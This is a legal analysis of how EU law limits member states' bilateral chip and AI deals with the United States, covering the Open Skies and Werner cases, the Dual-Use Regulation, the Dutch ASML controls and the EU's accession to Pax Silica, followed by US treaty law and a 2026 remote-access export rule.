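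A member state that signs a chip deal would have a weaker legal position than Germany had. The EU treaties deal with transport separately from trade policy, so the Commission had to show that each aviation clause affected a common EU rule. It would not have to show this for chips and chipmaking tools, because they are goods, and the EU has exclusive power over agreements on trade in goods. For AI models, the aviation cases are a closer guide, because an agreement on testing is not obviously about trade. The Commission could not win just by showing that early access to models gave one country's companies an advantage over their European competitors.

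### Why security controls on exports are trade policy

Because chip controls have a military purpose, a member state might argue that they belong to its defence policy. The European Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). In 1991 Werner applied for a licence to export a metal-melting furnace to Libya. That September Germany added such furnaces to its control list, for Libya only, because it feared that Libya would use them to develop missiles, and it refused the licence.

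In answer to a question from a Frankfurt court, the European Court of Justice held that trade policy includes measures with foreign policy and security aims. Otherwise, any government could take an export ban out of trade policy by citing its own security needs. A member state may therefore restrict exports only with specific EU authorisation.

Germany had that authorisation under a 1969 regulation, which allowed member states to restrict exports to protect public security. The Court read "public security" broadly, holding that serious damage to a country's foreign relations could threaten its security, so Germany could require a licence on that ground. *Leifer*, decided the same day, arose from the prosecution of men accused of sending chemical equipment and products to Iraq without licences. Koutrakos (2000), in *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods*, infers from these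 judgments that a national restriction must also be suited to its purpose and no stricter than necessary.

Two years later, the European Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to sanctions in *R v HM Treasury and another, ex parte Centro-Com Srl* (1997). An Italian company had sold medical supplies to Serbia and Montenegro, as United Nations sanctions allowed, and wanted payment from a frozen Yugoslav account at Barclays in London. After reports that traders were abusing the exemption for medicines, the Bank of England released money only for goods exported from Britain. The Court held that this policy restricted exports from other member states. Britain remained responsible for its foreign policy but had to conduct it within the common trade rules, and it should have relied on Italy's checks.

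Governments had meanwhile tried to keep export controls partly outside the Court's reach. When the member states adopted their first common rules on dual-use goods in 1994, they put the list of goods and the licensing criteria in a foreign policy decision, separate from the trade regulation. Each government had a veto over such decisions, and the treaties gave the Court no jurisdiction over them. Koutrakos argued that the Court could interpret the list and the criteria anyway, because the regulation did not work without them. In 2000 the EU moved the list into a single trade regulation, the forerunner of today's Dual-Use Regulation.

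*Werner* allows a government to refuse a licence for its own security reasons, but it does not settle whether the government may promise another country that it will refuse, which matters for chip deals. The Open Skies judgment suggests that the power to refuse does not include the power to make that promise. Germany was entitled to apply the EU's fare rules to American airlines, but it could not promise the United States that it would. A treaty promise also commits a government to refuse future licences before it has assessed them, which fits poorly with an exception for its own security.

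### Sincere cooperation when the EU has no exclusive power

A member state can break EU law by acting alone even where it has kept the power to make agreements. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out a duty of sincere cooperation, which requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out their tasks. The Court has used it mainly to stop one government from undermining a common position.

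*Commission v Sweden* (2010) concerned Sweden's attempt to add PFOS, an industrial chemical, to the Stockholm Convention. The EU and its members all belong to this treaty, which restricts persistent pollutants. The other governments preferred to wait, partly because of the cost of helping poorer countries comply, but Sweden proposed the chemical on its own in July 2005. The EU and its members share power over environmental policy, so Sweden had not acted in an area reserved for the EU. The Court still found a breach, because Sweden had departed from a strategy agreed in the Council and could have left the EU bound by a change it had not chosen. The ministers had not adopted the strategy in a formal decision, but the Court accepted the Council's discussions as sufficient evidence of it.

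The duty also applies once the EU starts negotiating. Luxembourg approved its own agreements on river transport with three central and eastern European countries after the Council had authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU. In 2005 the Court ruled that Luxembourg should at least have consulted the Commission first. If the Council authorised EU talks with the United States on access to AI models, a member state already negotiating its own deal would face the same duty.

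### Older agreements

Article 351 TFEU protects outside countries that made an agreement with a member state before it joined the EU, or before 1958 for the founding members. The state may continue to honour the agreement, but it must take all appropriate steps to remove any conflict with EU law. This can mean renegotiating the agreement or, if that fails, ending it.

The Court applied this strictly in 2009 to investment treaties that Austria, Sweden and Finland had made before joining the EU. The treaties guaranteed that foreign investors could move money in and out freely. EU law allowed the Council to restrict such transfers in some cases, such as when imposing sanctions. The three governments argued that no conflict existed because the Council had not restricted transfers to or from the countries concerned. The Court ruled against them because the treaties would have prevented them from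 applying a restriction immediately if the Council adopted one. A government may therefore have to change an old treaty because of a power that the EU has not yet used.

This protection does little for a new chip deal. Germany's aviation agreement dated from 1955, but Article 351 did not protect the commitments Germany made in 1996, because it does not cover later amendments. A government therefore cannot gain the protection by adding promises about chips to a Cold War treaty on trade or defence, or by signing a new agreement before the EU legislates. In 2022 the Court refused to apply Article 351 to a 1978 extradition treaty between Germany and the United States because Germany was already a member when it signed, even though the treaty was older than the EU's powers over criminal justice.

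### Security, arms and foreign policy

Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have cited this to argue that EU law does not apply to their intelligence work at all. The Court disagreed in *Privacy International* (2020), holding that EU privacy law applied to telecoms companies that a British law required to hand data to the intelligence agencies, even though the government's purpose was national security. Member states have more freedom in directing their own agencies than in imposing duties on companies.

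Article 346 TFEU has two exceptions that resemble the security clause in world trade law. A government need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take measures on the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material" that it considers necessary to protect those interests. The Council drew up a list of these products in 1958.

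The Court reads both exceptions narrowly, despite the words "it considers". In 2009 it ruled against Finland and several other states that had imported military equipment without paying customs duties, because they had not shown that charging the duties would endanger their security. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish armed forces had bought to test electronic warfare equipment, the Court held that if a product also has civilian uses, a government can rely on the arms exception only if the product was designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A processor built for a missile could meet this condition, but an ordinary AI chip or lithography machine would not, even if the Chinese army wanted to buy it.

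Article 347 covers war, serious internal disturbances and international tension that threatens war. The Court has called it wholly exceptional. Greece relied on it to justify a trade embargo against what is now North Macedonia, and the Commission sued. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Jacobs, thought judges could review such a claim only lightly, since security was "a matter of perception rather than hard fact". Greece lifted the embargo before the Court ruled. A government acting under Article 347 must also consult the other member states about the effects on the internal market, so it could hardly use the article for a quiet, long-term chip deal.

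Member states may also make their own foreign policy agreements, including defence pacts and intelligence arrangements. The EU's common foreign policy works mostly by unanimous decisions, and the Court has little jurisdiction over it. But *Centro-Com* showed that a promise to restrict exports is still subject to EU trade rules, even if a member state calls it foreign policy.

### How long enforcement takes

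The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state under Article 258 TFEU. It sends the government a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting a deadline for compliance. If the government does not comply, the Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice. Most disputes end before they reach the court. Another member state can also sue, but this is rare.

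The Commission sent Germany its letter about the aviation agreement on 20 May 1996, and Germany signed three days later. The case reached the Court in December 1998, and the Court ruled in November 2002, nearly six and a half years after the letter. The first judgment normally declares only that the state has broken EU law. To get a fine, the Commission must usually return to the Court under Article 260 and show that the state has not complied. While a case is pending, the Commission can ask for an interim order, which the Court may back with daily penalties, but it must show that the matter is urgent.

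If a case takes six years, a government could receive several generations of processors under an unlawful deal before it loses. The Commission also chooses which cases to bring, and it may be reluctant to sue over a deal with the United States while it is negotiating with the country itself.

A toolmaker that loses a sale because of the deal may get a ruling sooner by challenging the refusal of its licence in a national court, as Werner did. That court can ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, and in Werner's case the answer took about 20 months. If the refusal conflicts with EU law, the national court must set it aside. Unlike the United States at the World Trade Organization, the member state cannot block the outcome.

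### Why the deal can still bind the member state

A judgment against a member state does not cancel its agreement with the United States, because the United States is not an EU member and has not accepted the EU's division of powers. After the 2002 rulings, Germany still had to honor the rights it had promised American airlines. It had to renegotiate the agreement or end it under the agreement's terms, and until then it had conflicting duties to the EU and the United States.

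Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can escape a treaty only if agreeing to it broke a fundamental rule of the state's internal law about who may make treaties, and the breach would have been obvious to any government acting normally and in good faith. A member state could argue that American officials have known since the Open Skies cases that the EU controls its members' trade agreements. But lawyers disagree about whether EU law counts as internal law for this purpose, and the ICJ said in a 2002 dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria that governments have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional developments. The argument would be strongest for a pure trade treaty and weak for a clause whose status the EU's own institutions dispute.

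A government that is unsure of its powers should therefore include a short notice period in the agreement, so that it can leave lawfully if the EU Court of Justice rules against it.

### A checklist, applied to the example deal

A member state can test a binding agreement with these questions.

1. Does the clause mainly govern trade with a country outside the EU, including exports that the state restricts for security reasons? If so, the state needs EU authorisation.
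2. If not, could the clause affect common EU rules, or does it fall in an area that EU rules already largely cover? If so, the state again needs authorisation, even if the clause matches those rules.
3. Does the clause treat companies from other member states worse than the state's own?
4. Has the EU agreed a strategy or begun negotiations on the subject? If so, the state must at least consult the Commission, and it may have to hold back.
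5. Can the state prove that a security exception covers the clause?

The verdicts below again assume that the deal uses "shall".

Clause 1, on the 100,000 chips, is probably beyond the member state's power. The United States makes the only promise in it, but an agreement guaranteeing a supply of goods is still a trade agreement. The state therefore needs EU authorisation, although nothing in EU law stops Washington from licensing the chips without an agreement. The clause would also be defective if it reserved the chips for companies owned by the state's own nationals. A French-owned data-centre company established in the state could then complain of the same discrimination that airlines faced in the Open Skies cases. The state could avoid this by opening the supply to every company established on its territory.

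Clause 2, on chipmaking tools, is the clearest breach. It restricts exports, so under *Werner* it is trade policy whatever its motive, and the arms exception does not cover civilian machines. The member state may be able to refuse individual licences under EU export rules. But promising Washington to match American limits would break EU law unless the EU authorised the promise, even if every refusal were lawful. The member state would still be bound to the United States by that promise until it ended the deal.

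Clause 3, on testing models, is mostly outside trade policy because a public institute that checks a model for dangers is not buying or selling it. Whether the state may agree to the clause without the EU depends mainly on whether the clause affects common rules in the EU's AI Act. The promise to keep results secret from "other states" is riskier than the testing because it covers the other 26 EU members, and the state could not use it to withhold results that EU law required it to share. Article 346 might protect some details, but only if the state showed that disclosing them would harm its own essential security interests, and wanting to keep America's trust would not be enough.

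Clause 4, on sharing intelligence about smuggling, is the safest. Intelligence agencies may exchange information with foreign partners as part of the national security work that Article 4(2) leaves to member states. But EU customs and data protection law governs how officials may share information from customs declarations or company records. The EU also has a 1997 customs cooperation agreement with the United States. The member state should therefore limit the clause to its intelligence services and send customs data through the existing EU arrangements.

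## Applying the EU rules to chip controls and Pax Silica

A member state that wants to match American limits on chipmaking tools must use the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Regulation gives governments considerable freedom to restrict exports, but it contains no provision allowing them to promise another country that they will. The Netherlands used that freedom in 2023 to restrict exports of ASML's machines after private talks with the United States and Japan. A related problem arose in 2026, when some member states signed the Pax Silica declaration before the EU had decided whether to join.

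### Who decides on an export

The Dual-Use Regulation (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2021) is a trade law based on Article 207 TFEU and applies directly in all 27 member states. Annex I is a common list of items that companies need a licence to export from the EU. No government can remove an item from the list for its own exporters.

National authorities decide on the licences. A company applies in the country where it is established, and a licence from that country is valid throughout the EU. Officials must consider all relevant factors under Article 15, including national foreign and security policy and the risk that the buyer will divert the goods. Member states approved €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective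 control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25% of the value.

Other member states can sometimes influence a country's export decision. If a German dealer wants to sell a Chinese factory a listed machine stored in a Dutch warehouse, Germany handles the application but must consult the Netherlands, and a Dutch objection within ten working days binds Germany. If the machine is in Germany, the Dutch government can only ask Germany to refuse, on the grounds that the sale might harm essential Dutch security interests.

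Governments can also require licences for items that are not on the common list.

| Article | When an unlisted item needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4 | The national authority tells the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for military goods that someone exported illegally |
| 9 | A member state has restricted the item for reasons of public security or human rights |
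| 10 | Another member state has put the item on a published national list, and the exporter's own authority warns of a security or human rights concern |

Article 4 is not well suited to controlling exports of chipmaking tools to China. It covers military use only if the destination is under an arms embargo, which the Regulation defines as one imposed by a formal decision. The EU's arms embargo on China is a 1989 political declaration, which does not clearly meet that definition. National rules also differ. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 member states (Belgium only in part) that require exporters to apply for a licence if they have grounds to suspect one of the uses in Article 4. Germany, France and the Netherlands have no such requirement.

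Article 9 is more useful to a government that wants to restrict tools. The government does not need the Commission's permission, but it must notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons. Other governments can then use Article 10 to control the same item. This became possible only in October 2023, when the Commission published its first compilation of national lists (University of Liège, 2023).

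### How the EU list grew beyond Wassenaar

The Commission updates Annex I through delegated acts. It adopts these alone, under a power given to it by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block an update. Article 17 limits the Commission to items that match commitments governments have accepted in treaties or export-control regimes, so Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement also restricted the EU's list.

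Member states began to fill the gap separately. Anh Nguyen writes in Idriz, Kassoti and Larik's *The Legal Implications of the EU's Geopolitical Awakening* (2025) that seven of them adopted almost identical controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. The thresholds, which governments had reportedly negotiated in Wassenaar, started at 34 quantum bits with a very low error rate and matched those in Britain, Canada and the United States. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission warned that a patchwork of national controls could fragment the EU's single market and expose member states to pressure from other countries.

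The Commission's solution was to rely on commitments that Wassenaar itself had not adopted. The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that all the member states had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That wording was presumably meant to bring the new controls within Article 17. A company could argue that the controls still fall outside it, because the Arrangement had not agreed to them and Cyprus is not a member. But Article 17 refers to commitments that governments accept as members of a regime, and these need not be decisions of the regime as a whole. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to the update.

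The 2025 additions included equipment for making and testing semiconductors, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The November 2026 update extended the chip controls, as the National Law Review explains. The EU already controlled chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if they reach a density of 5.92 points per square millimetre of the relevant silicon. A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 on 500 square millimetres of this silicon has a density of 6, so it needs a licence. With 600 square millimetres, its density would be 5 and this entry would not apply. The update also added tools for cleaning single wafers and for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography,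 as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reported.

The Commission wants to keep using this method. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), it argued for keeping its power to amend the lists for another five years. In June 2026 it launched an evaluation of the whole Regulation. Any proposal to move licensing decisions from national capitals to Brussels would probably have to wait for the results.

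### The Dutch controls on ASML

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted what its chip toolmakers could sell there. It then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies too, because Chinese chipmakers could otherwise buy from them. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They did not publish it, so outsiders have had to infer its terms from what each government did next.

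In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government would require licences for some deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before ASML's most advanced ones. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same month. The Dutch rule, dated 23 June, took effect on 1 September. It was a national control under Article 9 and covered exports to every country outside the EU.

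The rule required licences but did not ban sales. ASML had licences to ship some of the machines to China until the end of 2023, but the Dutch government partly revoked one of them shortly before it expired. In September 2024 the government took over the licensing of the two mid-range models that the United States had restricted a year earlier. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for some measuring and inspection equipment.

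Nguyen argues that the risk of Chinese military use was a pretext and that the controls were mainly about economic competitiveness. Nguyen's evidence is that Washington had pressed hard for the controls and that ASML is crucial to the supply chain. Both facts also fit a security motive, since a government worried about Chinese weapons would focus on the same company. Nguyen accepts that the two motives are hard to separate for chips, which can power both businesses and weapons. The distinction matters legally because Article 9 allows controls for public security but not for protecting a technological lead.

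The Commission published the Dutch control so that other member states could act on it under Article 10, and did not sue the Netherlands. It used the wider spread of national controls to argue for a longer common list. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Commission argued that uniform EU controls would be more effective and create a level playing field for businesses. The Dutch government also called for stronger EU coordination in March 2024. With a common list, no member state has to introduce a control alone. But the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences, so Washington can press it to refuse them.

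### Whether the 2023 understanding was lawful

The Dutch rule itself was probably lawful. Article 9 allows national controls for public security, and the Court of Justice has read that phrase broadly since *Werner*, the 1995 case about the export of a furnace to Libya. The understanding with Washington and Tokyo is harder to assess because its terms are secret.

The argument against a Dutch promise to restrict exports is that export controls are trade policy, even when their purpose is security, and only the EU may make trade agreements. Article 9 lets a government restrict an export but does not mention promising a foreign government to do so. Article 29 provides for agreements with other countries on recognising each other's export controls, but the Commission negotiates them with the Council's permission. A Dutch promise to use Article 9 would be open to the same objection as Germany's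 promise on air fares in the Open Skies cases. The Netherlands may also have had a duty to coordinate with the Commission, which was then discussing export controls with Washington in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council.

The Dutch government could argue that it made no agreement in the legal sense. In fields of exclusive competence, Article 2 TFEU reserves legislation and legally binding acts for the EU, and a political understanding is neither. Article 29 also calls for member states to hold dialogues with other countries to make their controls more alike. The Dutch government adopted the rule under its own powers and still decides on each licence.

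Nguyen's broader defence is that export-control legislation is part of national security, where the EU has no competence. This view is hard to reconcile with *Werner* and with the Regulation's basis in trade policy.

Later events give the Dutch position some support. After the United States restricted ASML's two mid-range models in October 2023, the Netherlands waited almost a year before controlling them itself, so it probably had not promised to match every American limit. The delay doesn't show how firmly it had committed itself on the more advanced machines.

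A non-binding text can also break EU law, as Greece's proposal to the International Maritime Organization did. The 2023 understanding was probably lawful if the three governments only told each other what they planned to do under their own laws. But if the Netherlands promised to refuse certain licences for as long as Washington wished, the understanding was probably unlawful, because EU law lets the Netherlands refuse them only for reasons it has assessed itself.

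### How the EU joined Pax Silica

Sweden signed the Pax Silica declaration before the EU had a common position. Finland apparently did too, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Reports conflict on when Greece joined. The Greek technology site Infocom reported at the end of March 2026 that Greece had already joined, while the Italian economics site lavoce.info says it signed on 23 June.

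In March 2026 the Commission asked for permission to negotiate the EU's entry into Pax Silica. The ambassadors of the 27 member states, who prepare the Council's decisions, refused. France opposed the request and called the initiative an attempt to "colonise Europe", according to lavoce.info. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands supported the request. Supporters thought that Europe could not make enough advanced chips alone and would have more influence as a member, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Critics feared that joining would tie the EU to export controls designed in Washington.

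Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* describes the written assurances that the Commission used to win over the ambassadors. The Commission promised to consult the Council regularly and preserve European unity, because some governments feared that the United States would try to divide them. It also said that joining would not change the division of powers between the EU and its members, or their export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation.

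The Commission also said that the EU was joining on the understanding that the 2025 Joint Statement guaranteed its access to advanced chips, but the United States had only said that it would "endeavor to facilitate" exports. The Commission seems to have recognised this, since it also planned to ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions.

The ambassadors approved the EU's entry on 3 June without discussion, and the Council was due to adopt the decision formally on 8 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The Commission announced its signature on 25 June but probably signed a day or two earlier. Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026) reported the Commission spokesperson's statement that day that a senior official had travelled to the United States on 23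 June to sign the declaration. The spokesperson also confirmed that the Council had given its permission.

### Why the Council had to approve a non-binding text

Article 218 TFEU sets out how the EU makes treaties. The Council authorises negotiations, the Commission usually conducts them, and the Council decides whether to sign and conclude the treaty. Parliament must consent to treaties in any field where it normally legislates jointly with the Council, including trade, and must be kept fully informed at every stage.

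This procedure covers only binding agreements. In 2004 the Court of Justice rejected a French challenge to guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had agreed with the United States. Neither side had meant the guidelines to be binding, so the Commission did not have to follow the treaty procedure. But the Court added that the Commission does not have the power to agree to a text just because the text is non-binding.

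In *Council v Commission* (C-660/13, 2016), the Court explained who does have that power. Switzerland had agreed in a non-binding memorandum to help fund projects in poorer EU countries. After Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission negotiated an addendum that extended the payments to Croatia. The Council had approved the talks, but the Commission signed the final text without asking the Council again. The Commission argued that signing such a text was part of its job of representing the EU abroad.

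The Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign. It reasoned that judging whether the negotiated text served the EU's interests was a policy decision, which the EU treaties give to the Council. The Council's approval of the talks was not enough, because the Council gave it before seeing the result.

Council approval has since become routine for such texts. In May 2025, for example, the ambassadors began preparing the approval of a non-binding security partnership with the United Kingdom, according to an agenda from the Council of the European Union (2025). Because the Pax Silica declaration had been public since December 2025, a single approval could cover both its text and the decision to join. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is a new text, so the Commission would need new approval from the Council before signing it.

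### Whether Parliament should have had a say

In *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Perugini accepts that the EU followed the correct procedure for Pax Silica but argues that the procedure was undemocratic. Parliament held no debate before the ambassadors approved the EU's entry, and the Commission published no impact assessment. The Court has held that Parliament's role in making treaties should match its role in making laws. Parliament helped write the European Chips Act, so a binding treaty on the same subject would have needed its consent. Perugini points out that Parliament had no vote only because the declaration was non-binding.

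Perugini also thinks the commitment is greater than the declaration's legal status suggests. Pax Silica has working institutions, a training programme with Stanford University and a proposed $250 million fund, and taking part in them could make it harder to leave. Perugini wants the Commission to assess whether these features justify using the treaty procedure, or at least to refer the matter to Parliament voluntarily.

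There is also a case for the procedure. The declaration changed no EU law, and any legislation to implement it would still need Parliament's approval. Parliament can hold a debate without an invitation, and it can block updates to the control list. If every political declaration needed Parliament's consent, the EU would act more slowly and member states would have more reason to sign alone.

Perugini's practical concern is reasonable, but the case for using the treaty procedure is weak. The Court's test is whether the parties intended to be legally bound, and a secretariat or a training programme does not show such intent. The fund is also poor evidence of a European commitment, because the State Department announced the $250 million as American money. A voluntary referral would have given Parliament a debate without changing the declaration's legal status. Lavoce.info more modestly proposes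 that the Council publish the agendas and results of ambassadors' meetings on such subjects before the final vote.

### The member states that signed alone

Nobody appears to have brought a legal challenge against Sweden or the other member states that signed alone. A challenge would have been difficult because these states accepted no legal obligations by signing. The duty of sincere cooperation might still have applied, but in the case Sweden lost over the chemical PFOS, the governments had already agreed on a strategy in the Council. Their refusal in March 2026 to let the Commission negotiate did not amount to an agreement that no member state should sign.

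The Commission also had little reason to sue, because it wanted the EU to join, and by late June the EU had signed the same text. A case would be more likely if a member state signed a declaration that the Council had decided to reject, or used Pax Silica to promise the United States specific export controls.

### Clause 2 of the example deal

If clause 2 uses "shall", the member state needs EU authorisation to agree to it, and neither Article 9 nor the EU's membership of Pax Silica provides it. The EU could pass a law to authorise such promises. In 2012 it passed a similar law allowing member states to negotiate their own investment treaties with the Commission's permission, but it has no such law for export controls.

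If the clause uses the words "intends to", it is more likely to be lawful, for the same reasons as the Dutch understanding. It is still riskier than a plan to control specific machines, because it covers future American limits that the member state has not seen.

However the clause is worded, the state must carry it out under the Dual-Use Regulation. Suppose the United States bans all sales of an etching tool to China. If the tool is on the EU list, the state can refuse licences, but only after considering each application. If the tool is not on the list, the state can control it under Article 9 by giving the Commission precise reasons based on public security. An American request is not a sufficient reason, although American intelligence about Chinese military buyers might be. A safer clause would commit the state only to examine each new American limit and decide, under EU law, whether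 its own security requires a similar one.

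## What can bind the United States, and when federal law overrides its states

No outside body has the power over the United States that the EU has over its member states. Whether the United States keeps a promise about chips depends mainly on its Constitution, on Congress, and on how much discretion Congress has given the president. The president has broad discretion over AI chips, so he can promise another country licences without a vote in Congress, and his officials can tighten the licensing rules the next day.

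### The forms a promise can take

Under the US Constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the senators present must approve them. Presidents now make most binding agreements without that two-thirds vote, and lawyers call these executive agreements. Some go to both houses of Congress for a simple majority, as the 2018 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada did. For others, the president relies on an existing statute or on his own constitutional powers, and Congress doesn't vote on the agreement. All of these are treaties in international law if they pass the ICJ's test, but American courts treat them differently.

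| Form | Approval in Congress | Binding in international law? | Force in US courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Equal to a statute, but only if courts can apply it directly |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Yes | That of the statute that approves it or puts it into effect |
| Agreement made by the president alone | None | Yes | Can displace some state laws, but probably not a federal statute |
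| Political commitment | None | No | None |

Even a treaty approved by the Senate may have no effect in US courts. Texas sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

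In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Texas did not have to obey either the ICJ or the president. The United States had an international duty to follow the ICJ's ruling, but the treaties behind that duty were not "self-executing", which means that courts could not apply them until Congress passed a law. One of them, the UN Charter, says that each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, which the Court read as a promise that the government would act later. The president could not turn such a promise into domestic law on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the ICJ later found that the United States had breached its order to stay the execution.

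A promise that the United States "shall license" 100,000 chips a year has the same weakness. It describes future government action, so a court would probably not order officials to issue the licences.

Congress can also override a treaty that courts do apply. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers argued that a treaty entitled sugar from the Dominican Republic to the same duty-free treatment as Hawaiian sugar. The Supreme Court made them pay duty under a later tariff statute, because when a treaty and a statute conflict, courts apply the later one. The Dominican government could take its complaint to the president, and it would still have had a claim in international law.

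An agreement that the president makes alone is weaker still. In 1948 Canada agreed to export seed potatoes only to American buyers who promised not to divert them for use as food. One importer sold a shipment to a supermarket chain anyway, and the US government sued. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the agreement because the president had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for restricting farm imports. The Supreme Court later decided the case on another ground and left the point unsettled, but most lawyers accept that the president cannot override a federal statute with an agreement of his own.

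Presidents can usually leave treaties without Congress too. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power. Later presidents have also left treaties without Congress.

Congress has a right to know about many of these deals. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to report binding agreements to Congress. Since September 2023, the department has also had to send Congress a monthly set of non-binding texts that could significantly affect US foreign policy, and explain the legal authority for each. The Pax Silica declarations and the Technology Prosperity Deals seem to qualify. The duty does not cover non-binding texts made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and it does not give Congress a vote.

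### What the Export Control Reform Act leaves to the president

The Commerce Department controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress declared that multilateral controls are the most effective and that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective if buyers can find the goods elsewhere. It wanted the government to use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests.

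Congress gave this preference little legal force. When the Commerce Department uses the Act to control an emerging technology, the State Department must propose the same control to the relevant export-control regime. If the regime has not adopted it after three years, the US government may review its own control and decide to keep it indefinitely. The Act also gives foreign governments no right to licences.

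Companies have little chance of overturning these decisions in court. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies normally sue federal agencies for acting unreasonably or skipping public consultation. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department put on a trade blacklist in 2020 over alleged forced labour, argued instead that the 2018 Act did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because the usual form of review was unavailable, the company had to show that officials had clearly exceeded their powers, and the court thought it was unlikely to succeed. Companies can still bring constitutional claims and contest penalties.

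The penalties can be large, and they also apply to companies in allied countries. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending sensors and software worth about $72 million to Huawei without US licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. Bosch had shipped the goods from outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule made them subject to US law. US officials face no comparable penalty for failing to keep a political promise to Germany.

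The executive has used this freedom both to honour bilateral understandings and to disturb them. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences, and it linked the decision to the framework the UAE and the United States had signed in May 2025. The political commitment thus took 14 months to become a legal right for those companies. The bureau also gave as reasons the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to match its investments at home with investments in American data centres.

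South Korea had the opposite experience. On 29 August 2025, four days after its president visited the White House, the agency withdrew a standing permission that let a few foreign chipmakers, mainly Samsung and SK Hynix, send American tools to their factories in China. The agency gave them 120 days to obtain licences and said it would not license any expansion or upgrade of the factories. Washington later gave the two companies annual approvals, which it can decline to renew.

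### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of AI chips have needed a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale quotes the threshold as "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'".

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). It takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

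The threshold applies to the computing that restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data centre. Suppose a Spanish data centre has 20,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese carmaker that trains driving software. The operator needs no licence under the new rule, but it would need one if it rented the carmaker another 100. It could not avoid the requirement by moving half of the work to Portugal if the two sites shared their workloads as a single system. The operator would be exempt if the Chinese customer were an online retailer that used the chips only to recommend products, provided the supplier reported the arrangement.

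The rule can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator needs US authorisation if it later starts providing computing above the threshold. Operators that already did so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, officials presume the supplier knew about the restricted use. The rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies or located in allied countries, though officials will consider each application on its merits.

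The rule's separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries applies however the buyer intends to use the chips. Buyers there with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system.

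### Three signatories, one day later

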